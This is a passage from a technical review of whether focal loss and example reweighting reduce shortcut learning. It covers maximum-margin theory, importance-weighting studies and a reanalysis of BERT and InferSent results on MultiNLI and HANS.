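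3. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins have any real influence, and the coefficients point along a combination of those examples alone.
4. This property identifies the maximum-margin separator, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for coefficients of a given size. Equivalently, it has the direction of the smallest coefficients that give every example a margin of at least 1:

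$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Now give each example a fixed positive weight $w_i$. Its influence becomes

$$w_i\,e^{-m_i} = e^{-(m_i-\log w_i)}$$

so a weight of 1,000 has the same effect as subtracting 6.9 from the margin. Take two training examples with equally strong but unrelated features, and give one of them this weight. Its margin ends up 6.9 larger than the other's and stays 6.9 larger while both grow. That is a big difference between margins of about 10 and a negligible one between margins of about 1,000.

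In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain this more simply. A weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of an example, and copying an example doesn't move the maximum-margin separator. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the formal theory for fixed weights in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

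Training approaches this limit slowly, though. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks like $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of updates. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of updates, for instance from 1,000 to a million.

### The same limit for focal loss

Focal weights change during training, so focal loss needs its own argument. With two labels, $1-p_t$ and $-\log p_t$ are both close to $e^{-m}$ when the margin is large. Hence

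$$\text{FL} = (1-p_t)^\gamma\,(-\log p_t) \approx e^{-\gamma m}\,e^{-m} = e^{-(1+\gamma)m}$$

The tail of focal loss is still exponential. With $\gamma = 2$ it falls three times as fast as the tail of cross-entropy, as if every input were three times as large. Scaling all the inputs equally doesn't change the maximum-margin direction, so the limit should be the same as for cross-entropy.

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues does cover this case. Its conditions are:

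- **The training data are linearly separable.** This depends on the data, not the loss.
- **The loss is positive and smooth, and falls to zero as the margin grows.** Its slope must also not vanish for badly misclassified examples. The slope of focal loss is $-(1-p_t)\,g(p_t,\gamma)$, where $g$ is the gradient multiplier from earlier. It is always negative, and it approaches $-1$ as $p_t$ approaches zero.
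- **The slope has a tight exponential tail.** Its size must approach $c\,e^{-am}$ with an error that itself shrinks exponentially. For focal loss, $a$ and $c$ both equal $1+\gamma$.
- **The step size is fixed and small enough.** The starting point can be anything.

The theorem doesn't require a convex loss, which matters because focal loss isn't convex. With $\gamma = 2$, the size of its slope with respect to the logit rises from 1.06 at $p_t = 0.01$ to 1.10 at $p_t = 0.1$ before it falls.

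So a linear classifier with two labels ends at the same separator under focal loss as under cross-entropy. The rescaling argument also suggests that, late in training with $\gamma = 2$, the margins are about a third as large as under cross-entropy after the same number of updates. The steeper tail of focal loss and the smaller margins cancel out, so the relative influence of any two examples is about the same as under cross-entropy. Since focal loss also acts like cross-entropy at the start, any difference it makes must arise in the middle of training.

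This result does not fully cover the networks people use. For more than two labels, as in MultiNLI, Soudry and colleagues prove the theorem only for cross-entropy. In their experiments, Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, did not reach the maximum-margin separator. Their result applies to deep networks only in special cases, such as when only the last layer is trained, on fixed features. Some of the remedies that Yang and colleagues benchmark train the last layer this way. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) lists later work on deep networks with exponentially tailed losses. But a nonlinear network can have many maximum-margin solutions, so the loss might still influence which one training reaches.

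### When the maximum-margin separator uses the shortcut

Reaching the maximum-margin separator can be harmless. In the simple bird network, the margins are $s+b$ on consistent photographs and $s-b$ on breaking ones. The smaller margin is largest when $b = 0$, so the maximum-margin separator ignores the background.

The ability to memorise changes this. Suppose the background signal is 10 times as strong as the shape signal, and each photograph also has a private detail, such as the branch in the corner, that is 20 times as strong. Two ways of giving every photograph a margin of at least 1 are:

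- **Use shape alone.** This takes a shape coefficient of 1, so the sum of squared coefficients is 1.
- **Use the background and memorise the exceptions.** A background coefficient of 0.1 gives the consistent photographs a margin of 1 and the breaking ones a margin of −1. Each breaking photograph needs 2 more from its private detail, which takes a coefficient of 0.1. With 10 breaking photographs, the sum of squares is $0.01 + 10 \times 0.01 = 0.11$.

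Memorising needs a squared weight norm about nine times smaller than using shape does. The true maximum-margin separator mixes the two solutions, but on a consistent photograph it gets about nine times as much of its score from the background as from shape, so it misclassifies a new gull in a forest. This calculation depends on the number of different breaking photographs but not on the example weights. With 100 breaking photographs, memorising would need a squared norm of 1.01, slightly more than using shape.

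The theorem in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* makes a similar comparison, but with a noisy real feature. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the examples where the shortcut fails, while one that uses the real feature has to memorise a fraction of the whole training set. When the shortcut holds in at least 99.95% of examples and is much less noisy than the real feature, the maximum-margin separator misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. A classifier trained with group weights, but without the extra features needed for memorising, can keep that error below a quarter.

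### Experiments with trained networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of example weights fades in practice. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most ratios gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

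The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is slightly unfair because each weighted model's label was a majority vote over nine runs, but changing the weights did little more than changing the random seed. Mislabelling 5% of the training images made no difference, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated experiments of this kind and reached the same conclusion.

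Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while people typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. So the weights may still affect BERT's predictions when ordinary fine-tuning stops, although a pass through a dataset as large as MultiNLI involves many more updates than a pass through the paraphrase data.

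These were class weights, not weights on examples that break a shortcut. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* tests the latter, using true group labels to give every group the same total weight. In CelebA, worst-group test error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for networks wide enough to fit every training example. In Waterbirds, a linear classifier on random combinations of a pretrained network's features had its lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, with 90 combinations. Among classifiers that fitted every training example, the lowest worst-group error was 42.4%. Average error, though, fell as model size increased on both datasets.

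This is strong evidence against relying on weights alone in a large network. Focal loss uses $p_t$ as a proxy for which examples break the shortcut, and here even weights based on the correct group labels were not enough. In simulations, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when the researchers removed the shortcut or made examples that break it as common as examples that follow it.

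Discarding data worked much better. Cutting every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest one left 3.4% of the training images, and a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Weighting and discarding both balance the groups, but only discarding reduces the number of examples that a network using the real feature would have to memorise. Byrd and Lipton similarly found that removing images of one class changed the network's predictions, and that class weights didn't undo the change.

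### Weights that change

Adapting the weights during training often doesn't help with this problem, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Their theory covers methods that set new weights at every step, including Group DRO, which keeps moving weight towards the group with the highest loss.

The idea is easiest to see in a linear model with a squared loss and more coefficients than examples. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, so every update adds a combination of the training inputs to the coefficients, however the examples are weighted. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every example, so every weighting that reaches zero loss ends at that combination.

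Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Standard training, training with fixed example weights and Group DRO all converged to the same coefficients. Zhai and colleagues also prove a similar result for very wide networks with the squared loss, and for linear classifiers with cross-entropy.

The classification theorem assumes that no example's share of the total weight shrinks to zero, and focal loss violates this assumption. With $\gamma = 2$, an example with a margin of 10 gets a focal factor about 22,000 times smaller than one with a margin of 5, and the ratio keeps growing as training continues. The case against focal loss therefore has to rely on Soudry and colleagues' theorem, which applies to it as a loss function in its own right.

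Zhai and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations. Their networks are so wide that they behave almost like linear models, and the theory assumes very long training. Real networks also learn new features as they train, and the example weights could affect the order in which they learn them.

### Stopping early and regularising

One possible remedy is to stop training before the weights lose their effect. Wang and colleagues tried this on a 2% sample of CelebA, giving each group the same total weight. When they trained a network with weighted cross-entropy until it fitted every example, it reached 79.3% accuracy on a test set with equal groups, about the same as without weights (79.6%). When they instead kept the version with the best weighted validation accuracy, it reached 84.9%.

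That choice used group labels in the validation set, which focal loss is supposed to make unnecessary. Zhai and colleagues point out that early stopping doesn't always help either, citing comparisons in which reweighting methods still didn't beat standard training by much on real applications. In the theory summarised by *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights matter in finite training through their effect on the margin and how well they balance the training and test distributions.

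Another option is an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. This keeps the parameters from growing forever, so training never reaches the limit where example weights stop mattering. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the example weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This fits the theory, because dropout doesn't penalise large parameters.

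The penalty has to be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. Zhai and colleagues prove for very wide networks with the squared loss that if the training loss still falls below some small value $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised standard training by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In their six-digit example, a penalty of 0.1 changed nothing, while a penalty of 10 led to different coefficients for each method and kept the training loss above zero.

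Reducing reliance on a shortcut can lower accuracy on ordinary test data, because the shortcut helps prediction there. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between this reliance and in-distribution test loss.

Focal loss may need an even stronger L2 penalty than cross-entropy does. Where margins are large, focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ behaves like cross-entropy with inputs three times as large. Rescaling the coefficients to compensate divides the penalty by nine, which brings the solution closer to the maximum-margin separator.

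### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues blame the exponential tail. They replace it with one that falls like a power of the margin:

$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{[m-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}} \quad \text{for } m \ge \beta$$

Below $\beta$ the loss has an ordinary shape, such as that of cross-entropy. With an exponential tail, a weight adds a constant to an example's margin, and the constant becomes negligible as margins grow. With a power-law tail, a weight multiplies the margin instead. In the earlier case of two examples with unrelated features, a weight of 1,000 makes one margin 10 times as large as the other when $\alpha = 1$, and the ratio persists however long training lasts. According to Soudry and colleagues, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) had already shown that such tails don't lead to the maximum-margin separator. Wang and colleagues prove that the new limit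 depends on the weights:

$$\hat\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1} \sum_i \frac{w_i}{(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)^{\alpha}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i > 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

They compared the losses on their CelebA sample, training every network until it fitted all the training images:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 79.6% | 43.1% |
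| Cross-entropy, group weights | 79.3% | 43.1% |
| Heavier tail, group weights raised to the power 2.5 | 82.4% | 53.3% |
| Cross-entropy with Group DRO | 84.8% | 60.4% |
| Heavier tail with Group DRO | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| Cross-entropy, larger groups cut to the size of the smallest | 82.3% | 72.1% |

Fixed weights had no effect on worst-group accuracy with cross-entropy but were part of a 10-point gain with the heavier-tailed loss. Discarding data again gave the highest worst-group accuracy, though its standard error was 8.6 points. The Group DRO result is hard to reconcile with the theory, because changing weights raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points even though the loss was cross-entropy and the network fitted every example. Real networks evidently don't always reach the same solution under different weights, as the theorems say they should.

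Wang and colleagues found an advantage in losses whose tails fall more slowly than that of cross-entropy. The tail of focal loss falls faster, so focal loss doesn't offer this advantage.

### Limiting the margin

Puli and colleagues argue that an unsuitable preference for large margins can cause shortcut learning even in a model with fewer parameters than training examples. In their linear experiment, standard training reduced the loss to around $10^{-9}$. The model classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the shortcut held, but only about 30% when it failed. It had used the noise features to fit the roughly 100 exceptions to the shortcut in its training data.

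They prove that this happens when the shortcut signal is strong, the exceptions are few and there are enough noise features. The result concerns the maximum-margin separator, so it applies to any loss with an exponential tail, including focal loss with two labels.

Their losses encourage equal margins, which would rule out the shortcut in the simple bird network, because $s+b$ equals $s-b$ only if the background weight $b$ is zero. They prove a general version of this result for their linear task, provided that there are more examples than features. The condition matters because, in the example with private details, the solution that memorises the exceptions also gives every photograph the same margin.

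One of their losses applies cross-entropy to a damped margin:

$$\ell = \log\!\left(1+e^{-\tilde m}\right), \qquad \tilde m = m\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}\right)$$

The damped margin $\tilde m$ peaks at about $0.28\,T$, when the real margin is about $1.28\,T$. Increasing the real margin beyond that point raises the loss. Another proposed loss adds a multiple of the squared raw score to cross-entropy.

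These losses helped on CivilComments as well as on Waterbirds and CelebA. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic comments, and the shortcut is to rely on mentions of particular demographic groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.1% with cross-entropy to between 67.8% and 69.9%, with settings chosen using group labels in the validation set. The networks had more parameters than training examples, so the uniqueness proof doesn't explain these gains.

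Puli and colleagues also found that standard training depends heavily on its settings. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay (which has much the same effect as an L2 penalty) moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The best model came from the 13th pass through the training data, when the loss was still about 0.4 and was similar for consistent and breaking examples. A gain of a few points from focal loss therefore means little unless the researchers tuned the cross-entropy baseline just as carefully.

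### More weight for easy examples

Recent work on fine-tuning recommends the reverse of focal loss. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, wanted to stop a pretrained model from losing its old abilities when it learns a new task. Their method, FLOW, calculates each new example's loss $\ell_i$ under the pretrained model and fixes its weight at

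$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

An example with almost no loss gets a weight near 1, one at the median loss gets 0.37, and one at three times the median gets 0.05. The idea is that examples the model already handles well move its parameters less from their starting values.

Before fine-tuning, an image network scored 69.8% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After standard fine-tuning on one of six other datasets, it averaged 19.6% on ImageNet and 89.1% on the new task. With FLOW, it averaged 65.2% on ImageNet and 83.9% on the new task. When Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, was fine-tuned on mathematics, the FLOW version kept 5.4 points more accuracy on earlier abilities than the standard version but scored 0.8 points lower on a mathematics test.

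So fixed weights can have a large effect on a large network, at least over an ordinary fine-tuning run. But Sanyal and colleagues measured forgetting, not shortcut learning, and reducing one can conflict with reducing the other. Fazla and Hashemi used almost the same formula, with losses updated during training, to make a model rely more on a shortcut. If the hard examples in a new dataset are the ones that break a shortcut, FLOW would weaken the training signal for unlearning it. FLOW might help if the pretrained model already used better features than fine-tuning would teach it.

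Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, combine the two approaches. Leaving aside a term that rewards variety among the examples, their weights are

$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{-\lambda\,\ell_i^{\text{pretrained}} + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i^{\text{current}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. By default, $\lambda$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 during fine-tuning. Training therefore begins by emphasising examples that were easy for the pretrained model and ends by emphasising those that are hard for the current one. With cross-entropy, the final weights are proportional to $p_t^{-1/\tau}$. Unlike the focal factor, which never exceeds 1, this expression grows without limit as $p_t$ approaches zero, so a mislabelled example could dominate the last stage of training even more than it would under focal loss.

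## The direct test on natural language inference

Rajič and colleagues tested the argument by training sentence-pair classifiers with focal loss and scoring them on HANS, a dataset where word-overlap shortcuts fail. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.2% with cross-entropy to 59.5% with focal loss. But the gain seems to come from BERT answering "entailment" less often rather than getting better at telling entailment from non-entailment, and it almost disappeared when training ran for longer.

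### The set-up

They used the standard small version of BERT and InferSent, an older and weaker network that encodes sentences with a BiLSTM. They trained each model on MultiNLI and on SNLI with six values of $\gamma$ (0, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10) and repeated every combination five times, for a total of 120 training runs. The runs at $\gamma = 0$ are the cross-entropy baseline.

Apart from gamma, Rajič and colleagues kept settings from earlier work. They took BERT's from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), with one important change. They allowed ten passes through the training data instead of three and used early stopping, keeping the version of the model with the lowest loss on a validation set.

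MultiNLI's official test labels are not public, so they used the mismatched validation pairs for early stopping and the matched ones as the test set. They also scored each model on the "hard" subset, the pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis. None of these 120 runs used HANS for training.

If focal loss weakens shortcuts, accuracy should rise on the non-entailed half of HANS without falling much on the entailed half. It should also rise on the hard subset.

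### Accuracy on the three test sets

Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on the ordinary test set, its hard subset and HANS, in that order.

| $\gamma$ | BERT, MultiNLI | BERT, SNLI | InferSent, MultiNLI | InferSent, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8 / 76.1 / 52.2 | 90.3 / 79.7 / 58.1 | 69.5 / 55.9 / 50.7 | 83.8 / 84.8 / 50.6 |
| 0.5 | 83.8 / 76.1 / 52.8 | 90.4 / 79.8 / 57.2 | 69.1 / 55.6 / 50.9 | 83.5 / 84.4 / 51.1 |
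| 1 | 83.7 / 75.8 / 53.6 | 90.1 / 79.4 / 57.0 | 69.0 / 55.1 / 51.0 | 83.4 / 84.4 / 51.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 / 75.3 / 54.9 | 89.9 / 79.0 / 59.5 | 68.4 / 54.6 / 51.5 | 83.0 / 84.0 / 51.6 |
| 5 | 82.7 / 74.4 / 59.5 | 89.1 / 77.5 / 63.3 | 67.5 / 53.5 / 53.2 | 81.4 / 82.6 / 52.5 |
| 10 | 81.8 / 73.5 / 56.2 | 88.6 / 76.5 / 58.7 | 64.5 / 50.5 / 49.9 | 79.3 / 80.5 / 50.0 |

In all four columns, HANS accuracy is highest at $\gamma = 5$ and lower at 10. Accuracy on the other two test sets mostly falls as $\gamma$ rises. For BERT on MultiNLI, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 5 increases HANS accuracy by 7.3 points but lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on the test set and 1.7 on the hard subset.

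Over five runs, the 7.3-point gain has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it is too large to be due to chance. The 2.7-point gain at $\gamma = 2$ has almost the same standard error, so it is much less certain. HANS scores are noisy in general. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

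The results on the hard subset count against the argument. At $\gamma = 5$, accuracy there is lower than with cross-entropy in every column, and in three of the four it fell by more than accuracy on the full test set. Focal loss evidently didn't make these models rely less on cues in the hypothesis. Rajič and colleagues point out that the subset is an imperfect test because it contains many pairs that their models found easy. The column for InferSent on SNLI also looks wrong. InferSent scores higher on the hard subset than on SNLI as a whole, and five points higher there than BERT, a much better model. There may be a mistake in how the hard pairs were identified for that column.

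### Which answers changed

The table below shows BERT's HANS scores for each label after training on MultiNLI, averaged over the three heuristics. The fourth column gives the share of all HANS pairs that BERT labeled as entailed, which should be 50%. The last column is a measure of discrimination, explained below.

| $\gamma$ | Entailed pairs correct | Non-entailed pairs correct | Answered "entailment" | $d'$ |
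|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 4.8% | 97.4% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 6.2% | 96.6% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 99.2% | 8.0% | 95.6% | 1.01 |
| 2 | 98.6% | 11.2% | 93.7% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 92.0% | 27.1% | 82.5% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 19.8% | 92.7% | 13.6% | 0.60 |

Between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 5$, BERT's accuracy rose 22 points on non-entailed pairs and fell 8 points on entailed ones. The improvement appeared for all three heuristics and was largest for the constituent heuristic (from 6.4% to 36.0%). BERT at $\gamma = 5$ still got nearly three quarters of the non-entailed pairs wrong. At $\gamma = 10$, it labeled nearly every pair non-entailed.

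BERT had some ability to tell entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. If it had switched "entailment" answers at random until it got 27% of the non-entailed pairs right, it would have still gotten only about 76% of the entailed pairs right, not 92%. But the model trained with cross-entropy may already have had that ability.

Suppose BERT gives each pair a score for entailment and labels the pair "entailment" whenever the score is above a cutoff. Entailed pairs tend to score a little higher than non-entailed ones, but nearly all pairs score above the cutoff because the two sentences in each pair share words. Raising the cutoff would then correct many wrong answers without teaching BERT anything new about syntax, though it would also cause some entailed pairs to be mislabeled.

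Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, offers a way to separate the two effects. If the scores of entailed and non-entailed pairs form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{entailed accuracy}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{non-entailed accuracy})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the cutoff changes both accuracies but leaves $d'$ the same. Better discrimination raises it.

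For BERT on MultiNLI, $d'$ stays at about 1.0 up to $\gamma = 2$ and then falls. By this measure, the whole gain on HANS comes from predicting "not entailed" more often. If the cross-entropy model had used a higher cutoff that accepted 92% of the entailed pairs, it would have got about 34% of the non-entailed pairs right, compared with 27% for the focal model.

The fall in $d'$ from 1.0 to 0.8 may not be real, because $d'$ is sensitive when one accuracy is close to 100% and averaging over runs with different cutoffs tends to lower it. But there is no sign of better discrimination in the other three combinations of model and dataset either, where $d'$ is also lower at $\gamma = 5$ than at 0 (1.12 against 1.58 for BERT on SNLI, 0.19 against 0.30 for InferSent on MultiNLI and 0.13 against 0.33 for InferSent on SNLI). InferSent lost almost as much accuracy on entailed pairs as it gained on non-entailed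 ones (31 points against 35 on SNLI).

The same kind of shift may account for some of the HANS gain that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues got from forgettable examples.

Other remedies show a related trade-off. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports HANS scores for BERT trained with the help of a second, weaker model. Accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs rose from 10.0% to 35.7%, while accuracy on the entailed ones fell from 99.2% to 85.9%.

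### From three labels to two

How the scoring works may explain much of the shift. There are two natural ways to turn MultiNLI's three labels into the two that HANS uses:

1. Take the most probable of the three labels, and count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, convert labels this way.
2. Add the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction", and answer "entailment" only if its own probability is above one half.

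With cross-entropy the two rules usually agree, because most predictions are confident. With focal loss they can differ a great deal. Suppose the true probabilities for a pair are 80% entailment, 12% neutral and 8% contradiction. Solving the balance equation for the ideal focal prediction gives entailment about 59% at $\gamma = 2$, 48% at $\gamma = 5$ and 42% at $\gamma = 10$. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so the first rule always gives the same answer, but the second rule's answer changes to "not entailed" somewhere between $\gamma = 2$ and $\gamma = 5$.

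Rajič and colleagues do not state which rule they used, but their results at $\gamma = 10$ look like the second. BERT still scored 81.8% on MultiNLI. A model that never ranked entailment first could get only about two thirds of those pairs right, so BERT must have ranked it first for many of them. Yet it labelled only 14% of HANS pairs as entailed, even though word overlap normally pushes BERT towards "entailment". Even more strangely, InferSent trained on SNLI with $\gamma = 10$ scored 79.3% on SNLI but correctly labelled only about 5% of the entailed pairs in HANS. Both models' results are much easier to explain if the scoring added up the probabilities of the other two labels than if it used the top label.

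If this conjecture is right, the peak at $\gamma = 5$ is partly due to the same flattening, which at that value has changed some answers but not most. Training with cross-entropy and raising the cutoff afterwards could produce the same effect.

### Adding HANS pairs to the training data

Because MultiNLI contains so few counterexamples to the shortcut for focal loss to use, Rajič and colleagues ran a second experiment. They added 100 or 1,000 random pairs from the HANS training set to MultiNLI and trained BERT again. About half of the added pairs should be non-entailed, so adding 1,000 pairs should provide roughly 500 reliably labeled counterexamples.

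This should suit focal loss because the new examples are clean, directly contradict the shortcut, and are so rare (about one training pair in 800) that they seem to need the extra weight.

| $\gamma$ | HANS, none added | HANS, 100 added | HANS, 1,000 added | Entailed, 1,000 added | Non-entailed, 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.2 | 60.8 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 94.4 |
| 1 | 53.6 | 60.7 | 88.2 | 89.6 | 86.8 |
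| 2 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 82.7 | 88.5 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 67.6 | 87.4 | 47.7 |

With 1,000 added pairs, cross-entropy reached 94.2% and focal loss did worse at every gamma tested, reaching only 67.6% at $\gamma = 5$. The scoring rule can't explain this gap, because flattened probabilities would push answers towards "not entailed", and the focal model did far worse on the pairs where that is the right answer. It also did worse on entailed pairs.

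With 100 added pairs, the losses performed about equally, given how much the runs varied. With cross-entropy, adding these pairs, 0.025% of the training data, raised HANS accuracy by 8.6 points, more than focal loss did at its best in the main experiment. The model got 95% of entailed pairs and 26% of non-entailed pairs right, about the same as focal loss with $\gamma = 5$ and no added pairs, and it lost only a quarter of a point on MultiNLI.

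The added pairs come from the same source as the test pairs, so part of the 94.2% may reflect familiarity with the sentence patterns of HANS. This doesn't strengthen the case for focal loss, because the model that used it was also trained on those pairs.

This experiment counts most against the fourth premise, that a larger share of the gradient makes the network learn other features. Cross-entropy gave these pairs no special emphasis, and BERT learned from them anyway. But the pairs may never have got a larger share, because they did not stay harder than the rest of the data. In that case, the second premise is wrong. Rajič and colleagues did not measure the gradients, so their results can't show which premise failed.

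The second possibility seems more likely, because focal loss quickly shrinks an example's gradient as the model learns it. With $\gamma = 5$, it multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by 1.35 at a $p_t$ of 0.1, by 0.14 at 0.5 and by 0.002 at 0.8. If BERT starts to learn from the HANS pairs and their $p_t$ rises to 0.5, a single MultiNLI pair stuck at 0.1 contributes as much gradient on the raw scores as 17 HANS pairs. Under cross-entropy, it would contribute as much as fewer than two. MultiNLI has thousands of other hard pairs, and focal loss shifts the weight to those as soon as the HANS pairs are half learned.

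Early stopping may also have contributed. The validation pairs came from MultiNLI, so progress on HANS hardly affected which version of the model Rajič and colleagues kept.

### The effect of early stopping

Rajič and colleagues noticed that HANS accuracy kept improving in later passes through the data, after the point that their stopping rule had chosen. So they also scored BERT on MultiNLI without early stopping:

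| | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, early stopping | 83.8 | 52.2 |
| Best focal loss ($\gamma = 5$), early stopping | 82.7 | 59.5 |
| Cross-entropy, no early stopping | 84.1 | 64.8 |
| Best focal loss ($\gamma = 0.5$), no early stopping | 84.1 | 65.2 |

Dropping the stopping rule raised the cross-entropy score by 12.6 points, and focal loss then added less than half a point, which is within the noise. The comparison also gave focal loss an advantage, because Rajič and colleagues used the HANS scores to pick the best gamma. That gamma fell from 5 to 0.5, the smallest value they tried and the closest to cross-entropy.

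They attribute the result to early stopping, which they say left the models underfitted. Their learning rate schedule probably made this worse. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises during the first of the ten passes and then falls steadily to zero. Small updates at the end of training usually help a model converge, but a model kept after three passes would have finished with the learning rate still at 78% of its peak. The original three-pass recipe brings it down to zero by then.

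The stopping rule may also have affected the two losses differently. Mukhoti and colleagues found that growing overconfidence raises the loss on new data much more under cross-entropy than under focal loss. Choosing the version with the lowest validation loss could therefore have stopped the cross-entropy runs sooner, and later versions did better on HANS. This is a guess, because Rajič and colleagues do not report when each run stopped, but it would explain why their gain from focal loss vanished without early stopping.

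Other researchers' baselines show how much such details matter. These baselines all come from BERT trained on MultiNLI with cross-entropy, and all score about 84% on MultiNLI. Min and colleagues got 52% on HANS, averaged over ten runs, with a model that answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. They cite 57% for the 100 runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) reports 62.4%. These HANS scores differ by more than the best gain from focal loss.

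The 12-point rise in HANS accuracy without early stopping also suggests that BERT did not merely memorise MultiNLI's few counterexamples in the later passes. Either it learned something general from them, or its cutoff moved again. Accuracy split by label would help to distinguish these explanations, but Rajič and colleagues report it only for the runs with early stopping.

### What Rajič and colleagues conclude

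They conclude that focal loss on its own is not a good way to fight shallow heuristics, and they recommend methods that estimate the bias with a second model, such as debiased focal loss. These methods have higher published HANS scores. They think focal loss's regularising effect can improve out-of-distribution performance but doesn't teach the model to handle difficult examples.

They acknowledge that they tuned only gamma, to save computing time, and had no suitable validation data for choosing it. They still think the conclusion holds, because the same trends appeared with two models and two datasets. For future work, they suggest stopping training according to the loss on hard examples only, and trying stronger models, which might learn from those examples instead of just spreading probability across the labels.

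The negative conclusion is well supported for BERT on MultiNLI. The paper also claims, including in its abstract, that focal loss improves out-of-distribution performance, but the support for this is much weaker. It comes from the runs with early stopping and from an overall HANS score in which the shift in answers is not visible.

Nobody appears to have published a replication, although Rajič and colleagues released their code and the logs of all their BERT runs. The most similar work is a method by Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), which also gives more weight to NLI examples with a high loss but trains an auxiliary model to set the weights. Ravuru and Srivastava compared several remedies on HANS in 2026 but did not include focal loss. It would be useful to repeat the test with a fixed number of training passes, results for both halves of HANS and an explanation of how the three NLI labels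 were reduced to two.

### How newer models do on HANS

Better pretraining has raised HANS scores by far more than focal loss did. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI in the standard way and got 52.4% and 74.5% on HANS. The two models have nearly the same design, but RoBERTa had much more pretraining. This 22-point difference is three times the gain Rajič and colleagues got from $\gamma = 5$.

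Larger language models still have this problem. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* reports overall HANS scores of 69.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 72.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B after fine-tuning on a small part of MultiNLI. Both got over 99% of the entailed pairs right, so nearly all their mistakes were the ones the overlap shortcut predicts. A training method that uses written descriptions of the right and wrong ways to decide raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs by about 8 points for Llama and 5 for Qwen, while accuracy on entailed pairs fell by about a point or less.

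Models can also attempt HANS from a prompt, without fine-tuning on sentence pairs. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested Llama and Mistral models that had only been pretrained. These did poorly when the prompt contained no worked examples and much better with even one, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Madaan and colleagues found almost no overlap between HANS and the pretraining data they checked, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the improvement. Very small models still fail. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, barely above chance.

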